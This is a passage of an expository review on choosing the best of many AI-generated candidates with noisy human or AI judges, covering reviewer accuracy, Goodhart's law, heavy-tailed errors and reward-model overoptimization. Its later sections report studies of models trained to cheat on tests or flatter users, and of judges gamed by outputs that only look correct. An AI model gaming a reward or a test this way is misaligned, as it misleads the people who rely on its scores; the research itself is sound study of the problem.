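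Some automated searches already choose their final output this way. The method in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) searches for better scaffolds, the programs that organise a language model's work on a task. It tests the scaffolds on 30 items and keeps the best 30. It then extends the test to 60 items and keeps 15, extends it to 120 and keeps 8, and runs those 8 on all 300. The 30 scaffolds that survive the first round need 4,140 item tests in total, compared with 9,000 if each were tested on all 300 items.

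### When the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that the candidates differ. If the model writes 16 versions of much the same proposal, σ_q shrinks, and so does r, because the reviewer's noise stays the same. If the standard deviation of quality is 0.5 points instead of 1, accuracy falls from 0.5 to 0.28 and the gain falls from 0.88 points to 0.24. The winner's score would still average about 8.2, so the team could hardly tell from the scores alone that selection had improved quality very little. Near-duplicates also reduce the number of independent draws, so 16 candidates may count as only five or six.

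True quality may also be skewed. Suppose nine proposals in ten have a true quality of 5, the tenth is nonsense worth 0, and the reviewer's noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. Her accuracy is high, at 0.83, and the normal formula puts the gain from 16 proposals at 2.2 points. The real gain cannot exceed 0.5 points, because the average proposal is worth 4.5 and none is better than 5. Her accuracy comes entirely from spotting nonsense and does not help her choose among the proposals that could win. Hu and Tang found a milder form of this. A few of the rewrites in their data were catastrophic, and in such cases the normal model overstated how much of the winner's lead was real.

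Rare breakthroughs have the reverse effect. Suppose one proposal in 100 is a breakthrough, the rest are equally ordinary, and breakthroughs score on average two noise standard deviations higher than the rest. The correlation between score and quality is then only about 0.2, because nearly all the variation in scores is noise among ordinary proposals. The normal formula gives the highest-scoring of 100 proposals about a 6% chance of being a breakthrough, but the actual chance is about 27%. A random pick would have a 1% chance, and a perfect judge's pick 63%. Research may well be like this, since a few results often matter more than all the others together. But the advantage disappears if breakthroughs look strange to reviewers and score no higher than ordinary proposals.

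Many judges also give tied scores. Landesberg suspects that ties are a main reason why GPT-5 recovered 21% of the possible gain in his main experiment, when its correlation implied 27%. He calculated that, for a judge whose underlying noise stays the same, the share of the possible gain recovered falls from 57.6% with continuous scores to 54.9% with 20 score levels, 51.1% with 10, and 40.8% with 5. By this calculation, a ten-point form is a small handicap if reviewers use all of it, but a reviewer who gives nearly every proposal a 7 or an 8 is in effect using a two-level scale. GPT-5 used about 20 different values overall, yet in two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same question, it gave both answers the same score.

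The slow, endless growth of the gain with n also depends on the normal distribution. No proposal can be infinitely good, so the gain must eventually level off. Li (2026) proves in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* that the gain can level off even when quality is normally distributed, if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which produces large overestimates more often than a normal distribution does.

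The limit on average inflation doesn't depend on how the proposals' quality is distributed. The winner's error can never exceed the largest error in the pool. When 16 proposals are equally good, the winner is the one with the largest error and is overrated by 3.1 points on average, so 3.1 points is the most the average inflation can be for any 16 proposals judged with the same noise. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) proves a looser limit, √(2 ln n) times the noise scale, for any unbiased errors whose extremes are no more common than a normal distribution's. For the 16 proposals, this limit is 4.1 points.

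The gain itself has an exact form that requires no particular distribution. *Whether or Where?* (2026) writes the winner's expected true quality as

∫ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1,

where Q(u) is the average quality of candidates whose score is higher than a share u of all the scores the judge would give. The factor n · u^(n−1) puts most of the weight near u = 1 when n is large. For the best of 16, the winner comes from the top 10% of scores about 81% of the time, and for the best of 1,000 it almost always comes from the top 1%. If Q rises all the way up, generating more candidates always raises the winner's expected quality. With independent normal noise Q does rise all the way, whatever the distribution of quality. How fast it rises near the top matters most for a large pool, and a correlation over all the candidates can be a poor guide to that.

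## How well reviewers and AI judges rank research

Under the normal model, the gain from selection is proportional to the judge's accuracy r. Nobody can measure r directly for people or models judging research, because that would require knowing the true quality of many proposals. Researchers have instead checked whether judges agree with one another, whether they catch planted errors and, less often, whether their ratings match later outcomes.

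### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference (then called NIPS), and sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 26% of the 166 papers, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Each accepted roughly a quarter of the papers, so if they had chosen at random, each would have rejected about three quarters of the other's choices.

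The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers, after the number of submissions had grown more than fivefold. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. About half of the list of accepted papers would again have changed with a different committee.

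If two judges make independent errors, the correlation between their scores is the product of their accuracies, or r² if both have accuracy r. Under a normal model, if one committee rejects half of the papers that another accepts at this acceptance rate, their scores correlate at about 0.5, so each committee's accuracy is about 0.7. A committee consists of several reviewers and a chair, so a single reviewer is probably less accurate.

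Stricter selection makes the disagreement worse. If the same committees had accepted only one paper in 16, each would have rejected nearly three quarters of the other's choices. Beygelzimer and colleagues likewise concluded from their data that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary.

### Experts on AI-written research

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ideation Arena*, had 105 computer-science researchers compare research proposals written by 14 language models and several research agents. Each system received the titles and abstracts of the works cited in a published paper and proposed a new method based on them. An expert read two proposals on the same topic, without knowing which systems had written them, and chose the one more worth developing into a project.

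The experts cast more than 6,000 votes. When two of them judged the same pair, they agreed 56.8% of the time, with a tie counting as half a vote for each side. In small pilots with four experts each, agreement was 54% in biology and 56% in physics. Chen and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is hard to reconcile with the 56.8%, since agreement so close to chance would normally give an alpha below 0.3.

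Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, tested judgments of research at a later stage. They generated ideas in four ways, and an automated pipeline ran small experiments on each idea and wrote a report. Fifty participants with graduate degrees and relevant expertise each compared one pair of reports, and five people judged each of the ten pairs. Two people who read the same pair agreed 58% of the time.

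In a third study, two experts scored 50 AI-written proposals from nine systems on criteria such as clarity and soundness. Their scores correlated at 0.56 (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026, *IdeaScientist*).

These figures are on different scales, but the normal model can convert between them. If two judges' scores have correlation ρ, the judges put a random pair of candidates in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. The table gives the correlation between two judges and the accuracy it implies for each judge if their errors are independent.

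| Who judged what | Measured agreement | Correlation between two judges | Accuracy of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committees on conference papers | half of accepted papers in common | about 0.5 | about 0.7 |
| Two experts on 50 AI proposals | correlation of 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Graduates on ten pairs of AI reports | 58% of choices | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Researchers on pairs of AI proposals | 56.8% of choices | 0.21 | 0.46 |

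An expert's accuracy on AI-written research could therefore be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.75. The lower figures are close to the 0.42 to 0.54 that the reliability of single grant reviews implies. The 0.56 correlation comes from only two people and 50 proposals, so the true value could easily be 0.35 or 0.7. All of these accuracies are probably too high, because the calculation counts any preference two experts share, such as a taste for fashionable topics, as quality.

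### AI judges against experts

Chen and colleagues asked 14 language models to judge the same pairs as their experts. On overall quality, the models' agreement with the experts' votes ranged from 59.5% (GPT-4o) to 72.6% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview), compared with about 51% for random guesses. Most scored in the low or middle 60s. They did worst on feasibility, the question that matters most to a team about to pay for an experiment, and only three models passed 60% on it.

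A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other simply by being less erratic than any one of them, so it is misleading to compare these figures with the lower 56.8% agreement between experts. Suppose 70% of all experts prefer proposal A to proposal B. Two experts picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a random expert 70% of the time. By the same arithmetic, when experts agree with each other 58% of the time on average, no judge can agree with single experts more than 70% of the time. At 56.8%, the limit is about 68%.

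Two of the 14 models scored above 68%, which should not be possible if the expert and model figures cover the same comparisons and count ties in the same way. But the expert figure covers only the pairs that more than one expert judged, so the gap between 57% and 73% is weak evidence that a model judges proposals better than an expert does.

Artiles and colleagues compared a GPT-5.5 judge with their 50 participants. The judge agreed with individual participants 68% of the time, close to the limit of 70%, and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. Because there were only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% figure runs from 54%, which is near chance, to 80%, which is above the limit.

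But ten other raters in the same study scored ideas directly, and on overall quality they put Gemini's ideas last of the four groups, slightly below random combinations of concepts. In a separate tournament on a larger sample, the GPT-5.5 judge put Gemini's ideas second and the random ones last. The judge compared ideas on originality and coherence, which are narrower criteria than overall quality, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Still, a team could have reached different conclusions depending on which result it read.

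Liu and colleagues compared five AI judges with the average of their two experts. The best three judges correlated with that average at 0.51 to 0.59. The experts correlated with each other at 0.56, so Liu and colleagues concluded that the models are a reasonable proxy for experts. But an average of two experts is less noisy than one expert, so it is easier to correlate with. If each expert has an accuracy of 0.75, the Spearman–Brown formula gives their average an accuracy of 0.85, and a third equally good expert would correlate with it at about 0.63. The best three judges fall slightly short of that, with an implied accuracy of 0.60 to 0.70. With 50 proposals, the difference is too small to tell whether they are worse than an expert or about as good.

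Accuracy can be much higher on finished papers. In *LigBench*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave language models structured summaries of 269 pairs of similar conference papers and asked which paper in each pair had the better review scores. GPT-5 was right 82% of the time and GPT-4o 55%. In the pairs GPT-5 got wrong, the review scores differed by an average of only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 5.

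This test is easier than choosing among AI proposals for several reasons. The average of several reviews is a less noisy target than one expert's vote. The papers describe work that humans had already carried out, and they range from rejected submissions to conference highlights. The reviews are public, so the models may have seen some of the papers or their reviews during training. Still, the test shows that a model can learn to predict reviewers' preferences. Training on 15,000 pairs raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 51% to 71%.

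#### Ranking systems and ranking ideas

The expert votes in Chen and colleagues' study are individually noisy, but together they give a stable ranking of the systems that wrote the proposals. When the researchers recomputed the ranking from random halves of the experts, it correlated with the full ranking at 0.98 on average. Every system took part in more than 430 comparisons, so errors in single votes largely cancelled out. A team choosing among 16 proposals has only a vote or two on each, so a judge that can identify the best system may still be poor at identifying the best proposal.

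The pairs in Ideation Arena also came from different systems, some much stronger than others. The Elo gap between the top and bottom systems implies that the top one would beat the bottom one about 97% of the time. Part of the AI judges' accuracy therefore comes from distinguishing detailed proposals from thin ones. Sixteen proposals from one model would probably differ less, so the same judges would probably rank them less accurately.

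Chen and colleagues also reversed the order of the two proposals in 500 comparisons and asked 11 of the models again. GPT-4o gave the same verdict only 45% of the time, while the other ten repeated theirs between 71% and 93% of the time. Qwen3-Max, the most consistent judge, matched the experts on about 67% of these comparisons, while Kimi K2, which changed its verdict more often, matched them on about 70%. A judge's consistency therefore doesn't show that it is accurate, which was Si and colleagues' worry about trading variance for bias.

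### Judges and planted errors

Agreement with experts can't show whether a judge notices a specific mistake. *Time to REFLECT* tests this more directly. A language model inserted a single error into a research agent's work and left the rest unchanged. There were 140 errors in the agent's reasoning, 132 in its use of tools such as web search, and 200 in its final report. Two annotators with graduate-level training checked that each edited version contained the intended error and that the original did not.

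Fourteen models scored the original and the edited version separately, and a judge succeeded only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest success rate on reasoning errors (46%), and GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest on tool errors (55%) and report errors (48%). Several models did far worse, and two caught none of the 140 reasoning errors.

A score below 50% doesn't necessarily mean a judge did worse than chance, because a tie, where the judge misses the error and gives both versions the same score, counts as a failure. Missing the error still matters for best-of-n, since a tie leaves the choice to chance. Best-of-n also requires picking from a set, and these judges did worse at that than at comparing two versions. They did better when they examined single steps or passages than when they gave one verdict on the whole, especially on structural errors that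 a reader can notice only by following the work from one stage to the next.

### One judge and four answers

The clearest measurement of how much a judge's choices improve quality comes from chat answers, not research. Landesberg tested GPT-5 as a judge on four answers to each question. Two came from the same Llama model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with the dataset's reference labels, which he treats as a stand-in for true quality.

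The variances explain why GPT-5's correlation with the labels fell from 0.47 over the whole collection to 0.27 among the answers to one question. Differences between questions produced 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels, which leaves 26% and 19% for differences between answers to the same question. The overall correlation is the sum of a part from each source:

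overall correlation = r_between · √(0.74 × 0.81) + r_within · √(0.26 × 0.19).

With r_within at 0.27, the second part is only 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from knowing which questions tend to get good answers.

#### What the judge recovered

GPT-5's recovery was 21%, below the 27% that the normal model predicts. GPT-5 chose the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

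Ties, which affected two thirds of pairs, probably account for much of the shortfall. They were even more common among the top scores, where at least two answers tied for highest on 99% of a sample of 500 questions. Landesberg found that rounding GPT-5's scores to 20 levels didn't change recovery, but this is weak evidence about the effect of ties because GPT-5 already used only about 20 different values.

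Landesberg then gave the same model 7,000 pairs of answers side by side and asked which answer in each pair was better. Ties made up 4% of the verdicts, compared with 60% when he derived the verdicts from separate scores. Recovery rose from 21% to 61%.

If a judge picks the better of two candidates with probability p, and all mistakes are equally bad, recovery is 2p − 1, which is zero for a coin toss (p = 0.5). Counting ties as half right, GPT-5 had p = 0.605 when it scored candidates separately and 0.806 when it compared them directly, which gives recoveries of 21% and 61%.

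Among pairs of answers that GPT-5 had scored equally but whose labels differed, it chose the better answer 78.5% of the time when it compared the two directly. The improvement from direct comparison is somewhat smaller for realistic choices, because 500 of the 7,000 pairs matched a normal answer with a deliberately bad one, and almost any judge gets those right.

Direct comparison is less clearly helpful with four candidates. In a test on 100 questions with GPT-4.1-mini as judge, comparing every pair of answers recovered 12% of the possible gain, while separate scores recovered 26%. With GPT-5 on 40 questions, comparisons recovered 69% and separate scores 80%. An earlier analysis of 3,741 questions favored direct comparison, which raised recovery from 21% to 51%, but almost none of those questions had comparisons for every pair of answers. The tests on 100 and 40 questions are very small,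 and GPT-5's 80% with separate scores is so much higher than the 21% in the main experiment that the questions or the reference labels must have been very different. The result for two candidates is much better supported than any of the results for four.

#### From chat answers to research

How far these numbers apply to research is unknown. Landesberg found a smaller gap between the overall and within-question correlations on 512 maths problems with 32 answers each, where the reference was whether an answer was correct. The within-question correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%, as the normal model predicts.

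He also showed how easily a test can overstate a judge's ability. When he added the deliberately bad answers to the main comparison, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling the similar answers apart. A test of research judges that mixes strong proposals with nonsense would have the same flaw.

### Agreement with later outcomes

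An expert's opinion is itself only an estimate of quality, and far fewer studies compare judges' ratings with what later happened to the research. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence revisited the 2014 papers. They found no correlation between reviewers' quality scores and later citations among the accepted papers, but did find one among the rejected papers. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones, which is the skill needed to select the best candidate.

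Citations measure attention as much as quality, so a test based on experimental results is more informative. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* describes a test in which judges saw two research ideas and predicted which had performed better on benchmarks. On the ideas about language processing, 25 human experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that had trained on earlier examples and could look up papers reached 64.4% on those ideas and 77% on the full test. Models without this training, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance. Benchmark performance is only part of an idea's value, but experts' agreement with one another is evidently a poor guide to whether they can predict it.

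Li and Jacobson also checked their citation predictor on papers from early 2021. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with citations over the next five years and 0.47 with PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from heavily cited papers.

These correlations cover all the subjects in the collection, from mathematics to computer science, and Li and Jacobson deliberately did not adjust for differences in how often each field cites. As with Landesberg's questions, some of the correlation must come from knowing which subjects attract citations. Li and Jacobson mention an earlier model by Hirako and colleagues that reached 0.44 on computational linguistics papers alone. Although it comes from a different model, this lower figure is probably a better guide to accuracy on ideas that compete with one another.

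Artiles and colleagues broke papers on language models into reusable concepts and trained a model, using only papers from before 2025, to estimate which concepts belong together. The model ranked 1.14 million possible combinations of three concepts, and its top 10,000 included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025 papers, about 36 times as many as expected by chance. This shows that the model can predict some of what researchers will try, but a combination counted as a success even if the paper's method hardly worked.

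#### When one AI selects and another approves

Li and Jacobson's evaluation of their own ideas has no such outcome. The citation predictor selects the abstracts, and a separate language model compares them with abstracts made without the predictor. That model judged the selected ideas more impactful by a ratio of four to three. Li and Jacobson call it an unbiased judge, but its independence from the predictor doesn't make it accurate about impact.

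The margin is also small for the best of 32 candidates. If the rival abstracts had been single unselected drafts from the same pool, a correlation of only 0.12 between the predictor's scores and the second model's judgments would have produced it. The referee also preferred a general language model's choices to the predictor's. An AI judge's approval of ideas that another AI component selected therefore shows at most that the two share some preferences.

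Liu and colleagues' system raises a similar problem, because the language model that scored its outputs during training, Qwen3.6-27B, also scored the final comparison. In that comparison, the trained system led its strongest open-source rival, DeepScientist, by 14 points out of 100, mostly because of higher novelty scores. Two experts also compared proposals for 50 papers without knowing which system had produced them. In their judgments, the lead over DeepScientist was not statistically significant, although the leads over the other outside systems were. The experts may have judged too few proposals to detect a real difference.

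### Two readings of the same figures

Studies by Liu and colleagues and by Artiles and colleagues suggest that a good AI judge ranks proposals about as accurately as one expert, and Chen and colleagues' results are compatible with this. If so, a laboratory that now asks one colleague to sort proposals could use a model instead and lose little accuracy, and the model could read thousands of proposals.

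These judges are arguably too weak to pick a winner, as is a single expert. Choosing the best of 16 proposals with a judge at r = 0.75 gains 1.32 standard deviations of quality, compared with 0.88 at r = 0.5 and 0.48 at r = 0.27, which is GPT-5's correlation on chat answers to the same question. The higher accuracies come from tests that mix the output of strong and weak systems, so a team choosing among one model's proposals should expect results closer to the low end.

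Comparing a model with a reviewer helps decide whether the model should replace the reviewer, but trusting the winner requires knowing how accurate the evaluator is. Averaging several judges helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-27B ranked the competing systems much as the consensus of four other models did. This agreement could mean that the models are all accurate or that they all make the same mistakes.

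## What a biased judge does to selection and to training

If several judges make the same mistakes, averaging their scores reduces the noise but leaves the mistakes. Suppose the language model writes one proposal in ten in a confident, polished style that has nothing to do with quality, and reviewers of a certain kind all give these proposals three extra points. As before, the standard deviation is 1 point for true quality and 1.73 for the noise in a single review.

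A larger pool makes it more likely that the winner is a proposal the judge overrates. A random proposal is polished 10% of the time, but the highest-scoring proposal is polished 48% of the time in a pool of 16 and 93% of the time in a pool of 1,000. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 gains 0.73 points over a random pick, compared with 0.88 without the bias.

Averaging more reviews of each proposal makes polish matter more. With enough reviews to remove the noise, the scores spread out less, so the three-point bias toward polish has a larger effect, and 76% of winners are polished. The gain rises only to 0.87 points, whereas it would be 1.77 with a noiseless, unbiased judge.

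This bias wastes part of the gain but does not reverse it, because the judge still prefers the better of two polished proposals. With 1,000 candidates and one review each, the gain is 1.32 points. The result is worse if the polish hides a flaw. Suppose polished proposals are two points worse than the others, but reviewers score them three points higher on average. Compared with a random pick, the top-scoring proposal is then 0.15 points better when chosen from 4 candidates, slightly worse when chosen from 16, and 0.34 points worse when chosen from 1,000. A team could easily miss the problem, because score and quality still have a positive correlation, about 0.18, over the whole pool. Pushing a score so far that true quality stops rising or starts to fall is called *overoptimization*.

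### Two forms of Goodhart's law

The general idea is called *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Its popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens. The regressional and extremal forms need only selection by an imperfect score. The causal form arises when someone intervenes to change the score, and the adversarial form when another agent with different goals exploits it.

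*Regressional Goodhart* is the effect behind the optimizer's curse. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that only an exact measure avoids it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. It describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to correct for, because anyone who knows how reliable the scores are can discount them accordingly.

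*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selection reaches candidates for which the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. The relationship may have been only an approximation that worked for ordinary candidates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a judge that learned from ordinary answers, where longer ones were better, and so also prefers an answer that is far too long. Different rules may also apply at the extremes, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds its design limit.

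The proposals with hidden flaws behave the same way. Among proposals with ordinary scores, a higher score is a good sign, but most of the very highest scores belong to flawed proposals. Checking the judge on a few dozen typical proposals would probably not reveal this, because few of them would score that high. The discount for noise doesn't help either, because it assumes the relationship between score and quality is the same at every score.

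### Errors with heavy tails

Even errors unrelated to quality can ruin selection if very large ones are common enough. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, like the normal distribution.

Suppose two reviewers both have an accuracy of r = 0.5 and errors with a standard deviation of 1.73 points. The first reviewer's errors are normally distributed, and the second's follow a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom. Most of the second reviewer's errors are smaller than the first's, but she overrates about one proposal in 500 by more than 8 points, compared with about one in 500,000 for the first reviewer. The table shows the winner's average true gain over a random pick, in points.

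| Candidates | Gain with normal errors | Gain with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.43 | 0.03 |

When choosing among 16 candidates, a reviewer with normal errors and one with heavy-tailed errors are equally useful. More candidates always help with the first reviewer, but with the second the gain peaks just below 0.9 points at about 20 candidates and then shrinks towards zero. In a very large pool, the second reviewer's top score nearly always goes to a proposal she has greatly overrated, and since her errors are unrelated to quality, that proposal is on average no better than a random one. A proposal she scores 3.5 points above average is on average 1.0 points better than a typical one, while a proposal she scores 8 points above average is only 0.5 points better.

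*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for a selector that accepts every candidate scoring above a threshold. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted candidates grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, the average quality falls back to that of an unselected candidate. The second result also requires a slightly stronger form of heavy-tailedness, which the t distribution satisfies.

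Both results assume that error and quality are independent, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge is probably false. Independent errors can make selection useless, but on average they can't make the winner worse than a random pick. For that to happen, the judge must tend to overrate the worse candidates, like the reviewers who favour polished proposals with hidden flaws. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calls Goodhart's law "strong" when score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scores, and shows that this can happen when the error has a thicker tail than quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends such distinctions to errors that depend on quality.

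Whether real judges have heavy-tailed errors is uncertain. Kwa and colleagues examined two *reward models*, which are trained on comparisons to predict which outputs people prefer. For one of them, Starling 7B, they scored 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for texts with extreme scores, but found only small increases, from texts that the chatbot would almost never write. This suggests light tails, although tests on ordinary texts can't rule out rare large errors. A limit on the score also limits the error, since a reviewer using a ten-point form can't overrate a proposal by 14 points. Open-ended measurements, such as how many times faster a new program runs, have no such limit.

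### Best-of-16 with a judge that is easy to convince

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured how often a judge picks programs that only look right. A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems, 1,920 in total. The same model then judged each program without seeing a correct solution, and hidden unit tests (automatic checks of a program's output) showed which programs worked. If the judge accepted several programs for a problem, the selector picked one at random.

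With a single program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share of programs that passed the tests. With the best of 16, this gap grew to 59 points (95% confidence interval 51 to 67). The selected programs passed the tests 29% of the time, barely more than the 27% for a random program.

Some inflation would occur with any imperfect judge. If all 16 programs for a problem are wrong, selection can't improve the result, but the judge has 16 chances to accept a wrong program. To test whether the errors were specific to one judge, Zhou had other models judge the same 1,920 programs, and gave some of these models both strict and lenient instructions. The table shows the gap for the best of 16, in percentage points.

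| Judge | Strict wording | Lenient wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59 | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | not reported |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −11 | 72 |
| Ministral-3-8B | −9 | 16 |

A negative gap means the judge's acceptance rate was below the true pass rate. The programs and tests were the same in every case, so the wording of the instructions alone moved Llama's gap by 83 points. A winner's score from such a judge therefore partly reflects how the team worded its instructions.

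The judges also shared mistakes. In a related test on single programs, requiring unanimous approval by three judges from two model families still let through about 16% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

Having the judge write its own solution before assessing the candidate reduced the gap for Qwen3-8B from 38 to 23 points. It increased the gap for Qwen3-1.7B from 59 to 64 points because that model's own solutions were mostly wrong. The method needs a judge that can solve the problem, and a research proposal usually has no known solution to compare with.

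### When higher scores mean worse behaviour

The growing share of polished winners is an instance of a result that Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, prove for any unwanted behaviour. An output is misaligned if it shows behaviour the model's developers don't want. If the chance that an output is misaligned never falls as its score rises, selecting the top-scoring output from a pool gives a misaligned one at least as often as a random draw does, and the rate never falls as the pool grows. This is because a larger pool has a higher top score on average, and a higher score means an equal or higher chance of misalignment. If the chance instead falls as the score rises, selection reduces misalignment, and a larger pool reduces it further.

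The result suggests a simple check, which is to label a sample of outputs as aligned or misaligned, sort them by score and see whether misalignment becomes more common towards the top. Africa and Mani did this for models deliberately trained to misbehave, for instance by cheating on tests or agreeing with users' wrong answers. For most combinations of model, behaviour and scoring method, the misalignment rate varied by less than 10 percentage points across scores, so selection alone should have had little effect. But a flat curve over ten score groups is weak evidence about the top 1%, which nearly always contains the highest-scoring output in a pool of 1,000.

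### How far selection can move the outputs

Selection can move the distribution of outputs only a limited distance, a limit that training lacks. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the new distribution, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, measured in nats. For best-of-n, the ranks of the outputs determine the divergence.

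1. Rank everything the model might write by score, and let u be the share of outputs with a lower score. For a random output, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
2. A candidate with rank u wins if the other n − 1 candidates all rank lower, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n candidates could be that winner. Best-of-n therefore makes an output with rank u more or less probable by a factor of n · u^(n−1).
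3. The logarithm of this factor is ln n + (n − 1) · ln u. Among winners, ln u averages −1/n.
4. The divergence is therefore ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Ties can only reduce it, because the selector chooses at random among tied outputs.

Step 2 also shows that selecting the best of n can make an output at most n times as probable. If the model invents data in one proposal out of 10,000, the best of 16 will contain invented data at most 16 times in 10,000, however strongly the judge favors such proposals. With 1,000 candidates, the limit is almost one time in ten. The limit protects against rare failures, but much less against common ones. In the polished example, where one proposal in ten is overrated, a factor of 16 would be enough to make every winner polished.

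### Best-of-n compared with reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues made the first careful comparison of selecting by a judge's score and training on it. Because collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences. They then optimized a chatbot's answers against a smaller model, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

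With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score under best-of-n closely followed

gold score = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the small reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is four times β, for example, the peak is at d = 2, which is a divergence of 4 nats and a pool of about 150 candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using pools of up to 1,000 answers and then checked that it predicted the results for pools of up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the curve was d(α − β ln d), with different constants.

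They concluded that regressional Goodhart could not explain the fall, since under normal noise the gold score should keep rising with the judge's score. They attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because the answers moved away from those the small reward model was trained on. Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance.

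Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to reach the point where they got worse. That doesn't mean it overoptimizes less, because much of the change that training makes to a model is unrelated to the score. Gao and colleagues therefore warned against using divergence to compare the two methods. When they compared the methods at equal scores from the small reward model, the curves were much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between the small model's score and the gold score, but its gold score then reached a higher peak than best-of-n's.

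The same pattern appears when developers train a chatbot directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits this case, with roughly half the error of a quadratic curve. These experiments used another language model, the gold model, as the ground truth, so they show how one model's preferences diverge from another's. They would not reveal errors that the gold model shares with the smaller models.

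### Choosing n and softening the choice

The best pool size depends on how many comparisons the judge was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses a judge trained on M comparisons and a selector or training method limited to a divergence of K. In its theoretical model, the gain is at most proportional to the square root of the smaller of ln M and K. Beyond a divergence of about ln M, further optimization gains nothing and risks overoptimization. For best-of-n, the divergence is close to ln n − 1, so the useful pool size should grow at most in proportion to M.

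Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which they trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and found the pool size at which the gold score peaked. With the smallest judge, the height of the peak grew almost exactly in line with the square root of ln M (R² = 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit). A formula with ln M itself fitted almost as well (0.990), so the data don't clearly separate the two, although the square root fitted better for the larger judges. Growth proportional to M was clearly wrong (0.571). Under either formula, the benefit of more training data grows slowly. The square root of ln M is only about 40% larger for 300,000 comparisons than for 600.

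Stopping at the peak requires knowing where it is. Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to find it, but a research team would need real outcomes for a sample of selected proposals, and such outcomes are scarce. Li and Jacobson's choice of 32 abstracts was a judgment about where such a peak might be.

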